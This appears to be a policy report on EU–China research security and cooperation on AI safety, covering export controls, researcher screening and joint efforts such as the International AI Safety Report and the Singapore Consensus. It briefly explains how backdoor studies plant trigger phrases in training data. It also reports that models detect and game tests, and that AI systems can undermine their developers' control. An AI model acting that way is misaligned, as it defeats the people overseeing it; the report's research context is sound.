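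The clause on weapons of mass destruction applies to exports to any destination. If a European laboratory knew that its unlisted simulation software would support nuclear weapons work at the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, it would have to notify its export authority.

Britain closed the gap for its own exporters in 2022 by adding China to the countries covered by its military end-use control. British universities contributed to almost half of the papers in the China Science Investigation. The EU could also cover China by amending its definition of an arms embargo or by adopting its embargo on China as a Council decision. However, every member government would have to agree to the decision, and it would send China a political signal about much more than research.

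### China's own controls

China also limits what its researchers can send abroad. Its Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) keep a catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted, and exporters of a restricted technology need a licence. In 2020 the ministries added personalised recommendation algorithms and several language technologies, including speech synthesis. The controls cover technical cooperation as well as sales, so a Chinese laboratory might need permission before explaining to a European partner how such a system works.

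The data laws affect safety research more often, because testing requires examples of how people use AI. Personal data have separate rules from the security clearance for "important" data, and these rules are stricter for sensitive information such as medical records. A Shanghai hospital that wanted to share its patients' chatbot conversations would need at least an approved contract or certification, and a government review if the records covered many people.

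Chinese rules from 2024 exempt academic cooperation data from export procedures if the data contain neither personal information nor important data. Invented patient questions would normally qualify, but real conversations would have to be truly anonymous. China does not publish a complete list of important data, so cautious universities have a reason to refuse requests that the law may allow.

### The October 2026 understandings

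At the trade talks in Beijing in October 2026, the EU and China agreed to strengthen their dialogue on export controls through guidance documents, training, and exchanges between authorities and businesses. They also discussed "structural facilitation measures" for legitimate dual-use trade, according to Global Times (2026). Such measures could in principle help a laboratory that needs a licence, but the talks were between trade officials, and neither side's account mentions universities or research.

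The two sides also agreed to warn each other before adding to their control lists. Accounts differ on whether this covers items (Global Times) or entities, meaning organisations (The Brussels Times, 2026). Warnings about entities would matter more to researchers, since a university could learn before signing a contract that a partner was about to face restrictions. Neither version changes the definition of an arms embargo or adds AI to the list.

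### Judging the partner or the project

A ban on the Seven Sons, seven universities that spend about half their research money on defence, is easy to apply. Critics argue that it misses risky work at other institutions and blocks harmless work at these seven.

There is strong evidence that a ban on the Seven Sons misses other universities with defence ties. Joske found that the state defence industry agency had signed agreements to help develop 61 other universities, including Tsinghua and Peking. One of them, the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, was one of the original seven in 1961 but later left the group. A ban on today's members does not cover it, although it has at least seven defence laboratories and a defence electronics company is one of its supervisors.

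Shanghai Jiao Tong University also belonged to the original seven. In July 2026 it was the main organiser of a conference in Hong Kong whose topics included drone swarm control and aerial target tracking. Drone specialists from the Technical University of Munich took part, according to The Insider's *Технический университет Мюнхена «не видит проблемы» в организации совместной аэрокосмической конференции* (2026). The Munich university said it saw no problem and that its researchers had not presented military technology there.

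Sensitive cooperation may bypass universities. Eckert reports that a professor at the university of the German armed forces in Munich used his own company to help set up a research centre with a state-controlled Chinese firm. The centre helped develop motors that could be used in drones. The professor did not clear the project with his university and says he did not need to because the company is legally independent. He also lectured at an institute in Quanzhou co-founded by a branch of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Researchers at the University of Basel found that the institute had close ties to universities doing military research. A ban on the Seven Sons would not have applied to the company, the centre or the institute.

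Murphy makes the second complaint, about harmless work. He accepts that the Seven Sons carry a higher risk but opposes a categorical ban on work that has nothing to do with defence, helps outsiders understand China or leads to widely shared advances. He also thinks social science carries much less risk than engineering. A European ban would probably have a limited effect on the universities themselves, since by his figures between 76 and 90 percent of their English-language papers have no foreign co-author.

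Defenders of the ban reply that nobody can check what a Chinese partner will do with the knowledge later. German universities have to provide certificates of civilian use, but an export control officer told DW that it was "another matter" whether these were worth much. Researchers' plans can also change. DW's *How a Humboldt fellow joined China's military commission* follows a scientist who came to Germany on the fellowship and later joined a body of the Central Military Commission. Sonntagsblatt's *Deutschland verweigert Forschern und Studenten auffällig oft Visa* reports that an official told German media that even researchers not sent to spy may face questions from the intelligence services after returning home.

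This is a good argument against relying on promises, but it applies as much to a researcher at Tsinghua as to one at Beihang, so it does not justify singling out seven universities. The better reason for singling them out is that a laboratory at Beihang is much more likely to do defence work than one at an average Chinese university.

Extending the ban to every university with defence ties would make it consistent, but it would also exclude many of the people a European safety team would most want to work with. More than 150 Chinese universities hold clearances for classified weapons work, including Peking University, one of the country's strongest in AI.

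Didi Kirsten Tatlow, a journalist who co-edited a book on China's acquisition of foreign technology, told DW that Europe should not treat all Chinese researchers with suspicion. She favours stricter controls on potential dual-use technologies and background checks like those Germany already makes on Iranian researchers. For AI safety, controlling what teams share is more useful than vetting the researchers. The Chinese partner's later intentions matter much less if the teams exchange only test methods and scores that they would be willing to publish, but the partner's civilian status offers little protection if they exchange working attacks.

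## Screening by national governments and universities

Universities make most of the decisions about working with a Chinese partner or hiring a Chinese applicant, because little of their public research money comes from the EU. National governments decide how much advice universities get and whether to take over some of these decisions. The EU has offered a common method for assessing risks, but its use is voluntary.

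### The EU's common method

The method follows from the European Economic Security Strategy, which the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief presented in June 2023. They wanted to make the EU's economy more competitive, protect it against risks and build partnerships with as many countries as possible. In October 2023 the Commission added a list of ten critical technology areas. Its risk assessments with the member states started with four of them: advanced semiconductors, AI, quantum technologies and biotechnology. The list does not restrict any research by itself.

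EU member states unanimously adopted the *Council Recommendation of 23 May 2024 on enhancing research security*. It recommends that governments run an advice service, arrange for intelligence agencies to brief universities, and pay specific attention to research on the critical technologies. It also recommends that funders consider security when researchers apply for grants and look more closely at selected projects that raise concerns, without unnecessarily delaying funding.

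The Council gives universities its longest list of recommendations. They should check prospective partners, refer doubtful cases to senior managers, and limit access to sensitive laboratories and data to people who need it. The Council also wants them to train recruiters to notice worrying details in job applications, and to find out whether foreign governments' talent programmes impose undesirable obligations on the people they fund.

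A university assessing a project should consider its own vulnerabilities, the research field, the partner's country and the partner organisation. If a laboratory in Leuven wanted to work with a group at Tsinghua University on measuring how often chatbots give false medical advice, the university would ask whether the laboratory depends on Chinese money, whether the work involves critical knowledge, how China treats academic freedom and military research, and whether the Tsinghua group has defence ties. The field and the country would suggest a high risk, but the content of the project would suggest a low one. The Council gives no formula for weighing these factors, so two careful universities could reach opposite decisions.

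The Council wants policies to be "country-agnostic", so that universities look for risks wherever they come from and do not stigmatise particular groups. But its criteria for a risky country include "an aggressive civil-military fusion strategy", which closely describes China. In practice, the same screening questions therefore lead to different results for partners in Shanghai and Boston.

This principle also applies to the Commission, yet its 2026 funding rules name China. The Commission could reply that it excludes China partly because of a lack of reciprocity, which is a complaint about one country. The security reasons would be harder to defend this way.

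The Academic Cooperation Association, a network of exchange agencies, called the recommendation "void of binding provisions" in its *Adoption of Council recommendation on research security*. Universities face no EU penalty for ignoring it, and governments are free to adopt stricter rules. This could change with the European Research Area Act, a planned EU law on research. The Dutch government wants the act to include research security measures.

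### What the EU has built since 2024

The European Commission's main product so far is a report, *Research Security Monitor 2025* (2026), which describes examples from national governments, funders and universities but does not measure how many institutions check their partners or how often they refuse one. The Commission concludes that policies are at very different stages of development across and within member states.

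CESAER, an association of technical universities, writes in *Research security as a collective responsibility* (2025) that some universities may start with a single contact person, while others may need detailed policies and dedicated staff.

The Commission is also preparing a method for testing how well universities would handle an incident. In June 2026 it was still setting up a European Centre of Expertise on Research Security and a secure platform for checking partners. The platform could help small universities most, since they may be unable to pay for commercial databases or staff who read Chinese.

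### Dutch advice without names

The Netherlands has gone furthest in trying to turn advice into compulsory checks. In January 2022 it opened a national contact point for research security, the Loket Kennisveiligheid, where universities can ask about a planned collaboration. Several ministries and the intelligence services pool their knowledge and give a single answer, but the university decides.

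The Dutch contact point for knowledge security gave more than 640 pieces of advice in four years, according to *Aanpak Kennisveiligheid*, the Dutch Ministry of Education's 2026 letter to parliament. An evaluation found the service effective, but universities wanted more practical help with complicated cases and a clearer explanation of which technologies are sensitive.

The advice may be too general partly because universities must not send the contact point any names, CVs or publication lists. Punt's *Is deze wetenschapper verdacht?* (2026), from the news site of a Dutch university of applied sciences, reports that universities may not share even indirect clues to a person's identity. The government has drafted a law that would let the contact point handle personal data, including criminal records. The education minister, Rianne Letschert, planned to send the draft to parliament by the end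 of 2026.

### The Dutch screening bill

In 2022 Robbert Dijkgraaf, then the Dutch education minister, announced that the state would screen researchers and master's students in sensitive fields. The government published a bill for consultation in April 2025, according to the education ministry's *Stand van zaken wetsvoorstel screening kennisveiligheid* (2025).

The Dutch government planned to start screening in mid-2027, with about 8,000 screenings a year in fields including AI, quantum technology and microchips, according to Tweakers' *Nederlands kabinet wil vanaf medio 2027 technologiewetenschappers screenen*. Universities would identify where they held sensitive knowledge, and Justis, a screening agency of the justice ministry, would assess each newcomer who wanted access to it. Written answers to the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament, show that support staff would also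 have needed screening.

The screening would have covered many researchers for a check aimed at the most sensitive work. About 40 percent of those starting jobs in science and technology would have needed it, according to Punt's *Opnieuw uitstel screening van wetenschappers in gevoelige vakgebieden* (2026). Justis would have handled roughly fifty times as many cases as the contact point, which gives about 160 pieces of advice a year.

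Caspar van den Berg, who chairs the association of Dutch universities, said the bill would produce an unworkable number of screenings and make the Netherlands unattractive to foreign talent without guaranteeing more security. The newspaper NRC reported that the bill would cost universities tens of millions of euros. Letschert, who had opposed the plan as head of Maastricht University, told parliament in June 2026 that broad screening was not feasible.

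The Dutch Ministry of Education's *Stand van zaken screening kennisveiligheid* (2026) describes problems with the country's bill on knowledge-security screening, the first of which was deciding where to screen. Under the bill, universities would have designated their own sensitive units. Government lawyers concluded that universities would have to publish these designations, which a foreign intelligence service could then have used to find the units.

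Letschert now wants the government to designate the units. This requires people who understand both the latest research and the threats to national security, and she says such people are scarce and scattered across many organisations. In AI, they would have to decide, for example, whether a group that studies hidden triggers in language models belongs on the list, and review the decision as the field changes.

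The second problem was whom to screen. The governing parties had agreed to check only researchers and doctoral students from outside the EU, but the ministry had already found that this limit would not hold up legally. The bill therefore covered every new researcher, including Dutch citizens. Equal treatment made the screening fairer but required thousands of checks on people who were not under suspicion.

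The costs for government also looked much higher than expected. The education inspectorate was supposed to supervise the law but could not say whether it was able to, partly because it was unclear what counted as "access" to sensitive knowledge.

Companies were another gap in the screening. In May 2026 the government dropped a separate plan to screen their staff because it could have covered thousands of firms and cost tens of millions of euros a year, according to Punt's *Geen screening kennisveiligheid voor bedrijfsleven, besluit kabinet* (2026). If screening applied only to universities, an applicant a university had to turn away could still take a job at a company founded by its professors.

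The Dutch Ministry of Education's *Stand van zaken haalbaarheidsanalyse screening kennisveiligheid* (2026) confirmed on 30 October that Letschert is now studying a narrower law. It would cover fewer technologies and perhaps only researchers, not students. She has not said which fields would stay on the list, according to Vox magazine's *Plannen kennisveiligheid* (2026), and hopes to report to parliament in spring 2027. She is also considering requiring universities to run their own access rules instead, without state screening.

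A shorter list may not help AI safety researchers much if it still includes all of AI. The law would be more precise if the government named particular kinds of work, such as developing tools for breaking into computer networks.

### How Germany advises its universities

Germany has relied on advice from several organisations. The German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD), which funds study and research abroad, runs a centre that advises universities on international cooperation. In January 2024 it published recommendations encouraging universities to keep working with Chinese partners where this serves the universities' interests, while taking the risks seriously. It prefers case-by-case decisions to a general break in cooperation.

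The German Research Foundation (DFG), Germany's main funder of university research, recommended in September 2023 that applicants weigh the scientific benefit of a foreign partnership against risks such as military use, and explain their reasoning when the risks are significant. It does not rule out any country in advance.

Many German universities also have an ethics committee for security-relevant research, as the DFG and the national academy of sciences, Leopoldina, recommended. Such a committee would be a natural place to review a project that plants hidden triggers in a language model to study how to remove them, even if everyone involved were German.

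The German system depends heavily on researchers recognising and reporting problems. Institutions do not always have procedures to support this, as the audit of the CISPA cybersecurity centre showed. Asking applicants to describe their risks gives a funder little protection if their institution does not keep track of its partners.

### The China Scholarship Council

The best-known German restriction concerns researchers on scholarships from the China Scholarship Council (CSC), a body under China's education ministry that funds Chinese doctoral students abroad. In March 2023, DW and CORRECTIV reported that CSC scholars had to pledge loyalty to the Chinese state, keep in touch with its diplomats, and return to China for at least two years after their studies. Relatives or friends act as guarantors and may have to repay the money if the scholar breaks the contract.

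In June 2023, the university at Erlangen-Nuremberg responded by no longer admitting doctoral researchers funded only by the CSC. It argued that people bound by such contracts could not fully exercise the academic freedom that the German constitution guarantees, and it cited the risk of espionage. Bettina Stark-Watzinger, then Germany's research minister, welcomed the decision and urged other universities to review their links with the CSC. Several Swedish universities had stopped taking new CSC students earlier that year, after reports about similar contracts.

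This kind of rule is easy to apply because the university can read the contract without guessing at a person's intentions. It also fits the Council's advice to check what talent programmes demand. But it does little to protect knowledge. The same student can still join the laboratory and see its code if the professor pays her from a German grant. Chinese officials can also put pressure on students without a scholarship, for example through their families.

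The rule does not mention nationality, but it affects almost only Chinese applicants, especially poorer ones. The Council of the EU warns against indirect as well as direct discrimination. A university could reduce the harm by offering China Scholarship Council (CSC) scholars its own employment contract, though this would not release them from agreements they had already signed in China.

### One applicant, two countries

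Suppose a computer scientist from Nanjing wants to do a doctorate on finding hidden triggers in language models. She has a bachelor's degree from Beihang University, one of the Seven Sons of National Defence, a master's from Zhejiang University and a CSC scholarship. The Horizon Europe exclusion does not apply to individuals like her.

For example, a Beihang graduate who works on language models might apply to a professor in the Netherlands. If the personnel department notices Beihang on her CV, the university's security team looks at her background, the research topic and what she would be able to access. The team may ask the national contact point for advice, but it cannot send her name or CV. A detailed description of her master's thesis may also identify her, so the team can probably ask only about Beihang graduates who work on language models.

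No Dutch law currently requires the state to screen the applicant. A government task force helps universities comply with sanctions on transferring knowledge to Russia, Belarus, Iran and North Korea, but it does not cover China. The university could therefore hire her, refuse her, or hire her with limits, such as access only to public models. If a narrow screening law comes into force before she applies, she would probably need clearance if AI is still on the list. As a master's student, she would not need it if the minister leaves students out.

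In Germany, a professor can often accept a doctoral candidate directly. The University of Erlangen-Nuremberg would reject a Chinese candidate whose only income was a China Scholarship Council scholarship, but another university might accept her. The professor might also pay her from a German Research Foundation (DFG) grant and explain any significant risks in the grant proposal. The professor would also have to check whether the work involves listed items that need an export licence. The candidate needs a visa, and the authorities can ask the security services whether they have any information about her.

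In both countries, the result depends largely on which university she chooses and how its staff see Beihang. Neither the EU nor the Dutch contact point makes the final decision, so one Dutch team might approve her because her topic is AI safety, while another might refuse her because she would learn how the attacks work.

An applicant refused by a Dutch university on the advice of its security team may never learn the reason. The abandoned screening bill would have included legal protection, and the judges who advised on the bill supported the arrangements. Universities say state screening would be too burdensome, but it could give applicants a clearer decision to challenge.

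### A more permissive country

Hungary under Viktor Orbán took a much more welcoming approach to Chinese universities. In 2021 his government agreed with Shanghai's Fudan University to build a campus in Budapest, which would have been the first Chinese university campus in the EU. Thousands protested, and the project stalled. Hungary's research office has also run joint funding calls with China's Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST).

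Hungary voted for the 2024 Recommendation, as did every other member state. The vote committed its government to little, because each country chooses its own measures. The Commission's monitoring report gives no examples from Hungary. This is weak evidence about Hungarian universities, since the Commission chose examples it found interesting and notes that a country without a formal policy may still have safeguards.

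Such differences limit what a strict country can achieve alone. An applicant whom Delft refuses could work in Budapest with a group that shares unpublished results with Delft. Letschert told parliament that sensitive knowledge could still leak through countries that Dutch universities work with closely. Russo also argued that the EU's policy would depend on member states coordinating their positions.

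### Security, talent and discrimination

The Dutch intelligence service AIVD says China deliberately sends students and scientists to the Netherlands to acquire knowledge and technology, according to Bergshoeff's *Kennisveiligheid* (2026). The service has reason to keep individual cases secret, so outsiders cannot check how common this is. But the warning is more than speculation, since Delta reported that Delft University of Technology had unintentionally helped the Chinese military.

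Technology can also leave universities through research contracts. In April 2024 German prosecutors accused three Germans of passing technology to Chinese intelligence, partly by commissioning a study on ship engine parts from a German university through a cooperation agreement. The university would have needed to check who was behind the contract, because screening new doctoral students would not have found them.

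RAND Europe, a research institute, reported to the Dutch education ministry in November 2026 that universities lack the expertise to screen people without help. According to Cursor's *fraud complicates screening at universities* (2026), applicants can leave military projects or certain universities off their CVs, and some submit forged diplomas. Such fraud is harder to detect when a foreign government helps. An earlier Dutch study found that universities check identity documents more often than CVs and references. The applicant from Nanjing could therefore improve her chances by leaving Beihang off her CV, since listing it would attract suspicion.

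RAND recommends that universities, the government and other organisations share more information, screen people more than once and cooperate across Europe. Repeated checks would catch someone who acquires a military affiliation after arriving, but they would also prolong the uncertainty for every researcher in a screened field, including those who have worked in the country for years.

The talent objection is strong in AI because China now produces so much of the field's research. A laboratory that takes six months to clear a candidate may lose her to one in Singapore or London. But the Dutch universities' warning was a forecast about a law that never took effect, and universities have an interest in avoiding the cost of screening. The best evidence of actual losses comes from the universities' own checks. The Dutch broadcaster NOS reported in 2025 that hundreds of collaborations and job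 applications had ended on the advice of university security teams, though nobody has shown how many of these posed a real risk.

The Dutch academy of sciences and the research council NWO support a narrower law but still warn that screening could restrict academic freedom and unintentionally lead to discrimination. Applying the same law to everyone does not remove the risk of discrimination, because officials could still treat a degree from Shanghai as a reason for doubt. Checks based on specific facts, such as work in a named defence laboratory, would be fairer than checks based on a country or surname, but they would require more staff who can read Chinese sources.

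Researchers under pressure from Beijing can be victims, so the Council asks universities to protect foreign researchers from coercion by their home governments as well as check them. A student who fears losing her contract if she reports pressure is unlikely to ask for help, and the university may miss an important warning.

Dutch universities still choose their own partners. Leiden University is planning an exchange programme with Xi'an Jiaotong University, which reportedly has close military ties, and the first 200 Chinese students could arrive in 2029. If Letschert's law does not cover students, the state will not screen them, and Leiden will have to rely on records that RAND says applicants can easily falsify.

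## AI safety work that already includes European and Chinese researchers

European and Chinese experts have worked together on AI safety mainly by meeting at conferences, commenting on drafts and signing statements. Most of this work concerned research that was already public, so funding bans and export controls hardly affected it. Screening matters when someone wants to join a laboratory or see its unpublished code, and most of this work required neither.

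This work is easy to overrate because a long list of names from many countries looks like a research partnership. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes coordination, in which parties state shared views or pursue the same goal separately, from collaboration, in which they pursue it together. Its example of coordination is a statement that ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed in Seoul, and its example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that study the risks of advanced AI. Writing a report together also counts as collaboration under this definition, even if it involves no experiments.

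### Reports on other people's research

The largest joint project is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. It grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where governments agreed to support a regular summary of the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them. The first edition credits 96 experts (Bengio, 2025).

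China nominated Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report. The EU nominated Juha Heikkilä of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that applies EU rules to general-purpose AI models. France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain also nominated members. Others took part without a government nomination. The senior advisers included Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, Bernhard Schölkopf of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, and Gaël Varoquaux of the French research institute Inria. Zhipu, a Chinese developer of language models, was one of the industry reviewers.

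According to IISD, a Canadian think tank, the British government commissioned the 2026 edition. Its AI Security Institute shares the secretariat's work with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. The EU and China contributed experts, but neither is listed as a funder in the acknowledgements.

Outside specialists read early drafts of the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, and then the advisory panel, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups commented on a combined draft (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The writers decided which comments to accept, so a Chinese or EU nominee could object to a sentence but could not veto it. In the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary of each report line by line. The AI report's procedure is faster and probably allows blunter language, but its findings do not bind any government. Panel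 members are only expected to share and promote the findings in their own countries, according to the British government's list of members.

European researchers had a larger role than Chinese researchers in writing the International AI Safety Report. Carina Prunkl of Inria was one of the two lead writers of the 2026 edition, and Maksym Andriushchenko of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen led a chapter. The only writer from a mainland Chinese organisation in either edition was Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing group that works on AI safety. No Chinese company, including Zhipu, appears among the 2026 reviewers. China is still listed among the governments and organisations that nominated panel members, but the United States, which nominated someone for the first edition, is not.

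Both editions summarise published research and contain no new experiments. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become harder to test models reliably before release, because models more often recognise that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Chinese and European laboratories would face this problem equally, so the finding matters for any joint project.

The United Nations has a similar body with a broader scope. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a 40-member scientific panel on AI to summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The panel may not cover military AI, and no more than two members may share a nationality. The UN supports the panel from existing budgets and invites voluntary donations, which it must make public. The Assembly approved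 the members by 117 votes to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists two Chinese members, Haitao Song and Jian Wang, and ten nationals of EU countries. Wang founded Alibaba's cloud computing business and now directs Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou. Three of the ten EU nationals work mainly outside the EU: Anna Korhonen at Cambridge, Aleksandra Korolova at Princeton, and Silvio Savarese at Stanford and the software company Salesforce. Tegawendé Bissyandé, the member from Burkina Faso, is a professor in Luxembourg with a European Research Council grant. The UN counts people by nationality, whereas Horizon Europe goes by where their employer is established.

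All 40 members formally serve in a personal capacity, but some have less freedom to act independently than others. Wang runs a laboratory that a Chinese provincial government helped set up, so he may find it harder to contradict his government than a professor in Vienna would.

The UN panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first full report is due in 2027. The United Nations (2026) called the preliminary report the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Bengio's report on AI risks had appeared eighteen months earlier, so that description is accurate only if covering opportunities is what sets the UN report apart. The panel covers subjects from child safety to the economy, so technical safety is a small part of its work.

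### Agreed priorities and red lines

In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on which technical safety problems most need research. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sorts these problems into three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release.

At least 13 contributors worked at Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai AI Laboratory or the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Contributors also included Simon Moeller of the EU AI Office, Agnes Delaborde of INESIA (the French AI safety institute) and Meindert Kamphuis of the Dutch economics ministry. All of them took part "in their individual capacities", so Moeller's participation does not commit the Commission.

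A committee of eight wrote the first draft of the Consensus, and the participants commented on it over several rounds. Two of the eight, Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang, came from Tsinghua, and none came from an EU institution. The committee started from existing research agendas, many of them by British and American bodies such as the UK's AI safety institute, Anthropic and OpenAI. The Consensus is therefore good evidence that Chinese and EU researchers can accept the same list of problems, but weaker evidence that they would have chosen it themselves.

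Singapore hosted the Singapore Conference on AI, which produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, and two officials from the country's media and technology regulator helped coordinate the writing. It calls itself a "living document" and says it should spur research collaboration, but it came with no research funding. Its most practical contribution to a joint project may be a table of definitions. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so two laboratories could agree to work on "AI safety" when one of them means protection against hackers.

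The International Dialogues on AI Safety are smaller meetings where senior scientists agree on short statements. Bengio, Yao, Zhang and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, convened the first one near Oxford in October 2023. The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from companies' AI laboratories, organises the meetings. Its account, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists three more in Beijing in March 2024, Venice in September 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025.

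In Beijing, the scientists proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval or helping build weapons of mass destruction. The Shanghai statement was about deception. Its signatories wrote that some AI systems can already undermine their creators' attempts to control them, and asked for an international body to help verify that developers respect the red lines.

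The Venice statement is the most relevant to research cooperation. The scientists called AI safety a "global public good" and asked governments to treat it as a distinct area for academic and technical cooperation. They also wanted more funding for research on verifying companies' and governments' safety claims. Sixteen months later, the EU's new funding rules closed Cluster 4 to Chinese organisations, with no general exception for safety. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* described the Venice statement as the group's most substantive consensus up to then. This is not an independent judgement, because the magazine's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, hosted the meeting.

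Very few people from the EU have signed these statements. The Venice signatories include 12 people from mainland China but only two with posts in the EU: Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, and Sebastian Hallensleben, a German standards expert who chairs the European committee that writes technical standards for the EU's AI law. Nobody from an EU university or government signed in Oxford or Beijing, although an official of the Paris-based OECD signed in Oxford. The dialogues mainly connect Chinese scientists with North American and British ones.

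Chinese and European experts have also met without the Americans. From 2024 to 2025, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Geneva-based mediation organisation, held four closed meetings on AI and international security. *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (CISS, 2026) summarises them. "Track II" means unofficial talks between experts who can pass ideas to their governments. Such talks are not research, but they can cover military questions that the UN panel has to leave out.

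It is hard to show that statements and dialogues change anything. The organisers of the Beijing meeting report that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines, but this is weak evidence because polite hosts would probably do so anyway. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025), an American think tank, offers better evidence. Its researchers trace China's AI safety institute back to a small group of Chinese scientists who became concerned about safety in the late 2010s. They conclude that senior Chinese figures helped make safety a legitimate policy subject in China by attending the Bletchley summit and signing a global statement about the risk of human extinction from AI. If so, signing the statement helped to create the institute.

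### The safety institutes

That institution is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a group of existing Chinese research bodies. Its leaders include Xue Lan, Yi Zeng and Andrew Yao, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, a research group in California, wants an international agreement to halt development of the most advanced AI, so it has a reason to emphasise encouraging signs from China. The report dates the association's founding to June 2025, although the association had already presented itself at the Paris AI summit that February.

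The EU's closest equivalent is the AI Office, which is both a safety institute and a regulator. The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to advise the office on methods for evaluating models and to warn it about serious risks. The office's regulatory role complicates joint work with China. If it tested a Chinese company's model with the Chinese association, the company might fear that the results would later appear in an enforcement case. This would be less of a problem with a national institute that has no regulatory powers, such as France's.

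Governments do most of their joint testing through the international network of AI safety institutes. The network began in November 2024 with ten members, including the EU, France, the UK, the United States and Singapore. China was not a founding member, and its AI safety association does not appear to have joined since.

In one of the network's joint tests in 2025, institutes from nine members, including the EU and France, checked whether the safeguards of two AI models worked as well in other languages as in English. One model was French and the other came from Google. The institutes translated the same risky requests into ten languages, sent them to both models, and compared an automated judge's ratings of the answers with those of people who spoke the language. The safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English.

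Mandarin was one of the ten languages, although no Chinese institute took part. Singapore has many Mandarin speakers, so the network did not need China for translation. A Chinese institute could have added knowledge of how people in China try to misuse chatbots, and perhaps a Chinese model to test.

No joint test by the AI Office and a Chinese institute has been published. The United States has done little more with China. Bucknall and colleagues describe contacts on AI between the US and Chinese governments as much more limited than those between the two countries' universities and companies. Their examples of government contacts are an official dialogue in Geneva in May 2024 and an agreement that November to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

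### Papers with experiments

Researchers from the EU and China run AI safety experiments together, mostly for academic papers that no government planned. The best-documented examples are the papers on backdoors and model theft that Handelsblatt found at CISPA, the German cybersecurity centre.

In a typical backdoor study, researchers add a trigger, such as an odd phrase, to a small share of the training examples and pair it with a bad answer. After training, they measure how often the model behaves normally without the trigger and how often it misbehaves with it. They then apply a defence, for example by retraining the model on clean data, and measure both rates again. A good defence stops the trigger from working without making the model worse at its normal tasks.

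Two laboratories can easily divide this work. One might build the attacks while the other tries to find them without knowing the trigger, which is a fairer test than having one team do both. But to repeat each other's results, they have to share the poisoned models and the code that made them. This is collaboration in Bucknall's sense, and it involves the kind of unpublished material that worried the auditors at CISPA.

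This work, like much joint AI research, does not depend on Horizon Europe. CISPA belongs to Germany's Helmholtz Association, whose centres get most of their basic funding from the federal government.

Bucknall and colleagues found that most AI safety papers by researchers in the US had no foreign co-author. Among those that did, China overtook the UK as the most common partner country in 2017 and still held that position in 2022, the last year with complete data. Scientists in the two main rival countries therefore produced joint safety research for years while their governments had barely begun to talk. Bucknall's paper on how rivals could cooperate has 22 authors, none of whom lists a Chinese institution.

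### Whom the participants represented

| Work | Main funder or host | From the EU | From China | New experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | British government | Nominees of the EU and six member states; individual writers and advisers | One government nominee; individual advisers and one writer | No |
| UN scientific panel | UN budget and donations | Ten nationals, as individuals | Two nationals, as individuals | No |
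| Singapore Consensus | Singapore's government | Individuals, including officials | Individuals | No |
| International Dialogues | Safe AI Forum and local hosts | Two signatories in Venice, as individuals | Twelve signatories in Venice, as individuals | No |
| Network of safety institutes | Members | The AI Office and France's institute | None | Yes |
| CISPA's joint papers | Mostly public money | Employees of a German centre | Employees of Chinese institutions | Yes |

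EU and Chinese officials have sat on the same body but have not run experiments together. The clearest case of someone taking part for the EU itself is Heikkilä, who had a seat on the Safety Report's advisory panel, where his role was to comment on a text. The other EU officials and professors spoke for themselves, which made it easier for them to attend but lets the Commission ignore what they signed.

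The Commission sends staff to discuss safety with Chinese scientists but bars Chinese organisations from its call on safe frontier AI. These policies are more consistent than they may seem, because participants in Singapore discussed published ideas, whereas a research project would have given the partners access to each other's code and unpublished results. Experiments also cost more than statements, which need only a venue and travel. A two-year testing project needs salaries, computing power and a contract on who owns the results, and no European or Chinese funder has yet offered these for a joint AI safety programme.

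The four international efforts are also less independent of each other than they look. Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel, helped draft the Singapore Consensus and convened the dialogues. Yi Zeng took part in all of these except the UN panel, and he also helps lead the Chinese association. This overlap makes it easier to carry ideas from one forum to the next, but agreement among the same dozen people in four forums is weaker evidence of consensus than agreement among four separate groups would be.

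The contacts are also fragile. Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most prominent scientists in the dialogues, are in their late seventies. Their potential successors are now doctoral students and junior researchers, who usually get to know foreign colleagues by spending months in the same laboratory. The new funding rules and university checks make such stays harder to arrange, although they don't restrict the conferences.

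## Five possible joint AI safety projects tested against the rules

The scientists who met in Singapore and Venice agreed on which AI safety problems matter, but their lists do not show whether a laboratory in Delft can safely work on one of them with a laboratory in Beijing. Bucknall and colleagues came closer to an answer in a 2025 paper that rates areas of safety research by the risks of cooperation between geopolitical rivals. A joint project also has to be legal, and the law does not always permit low-risk projects or forbid risky ones.

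### The risks in each area of research

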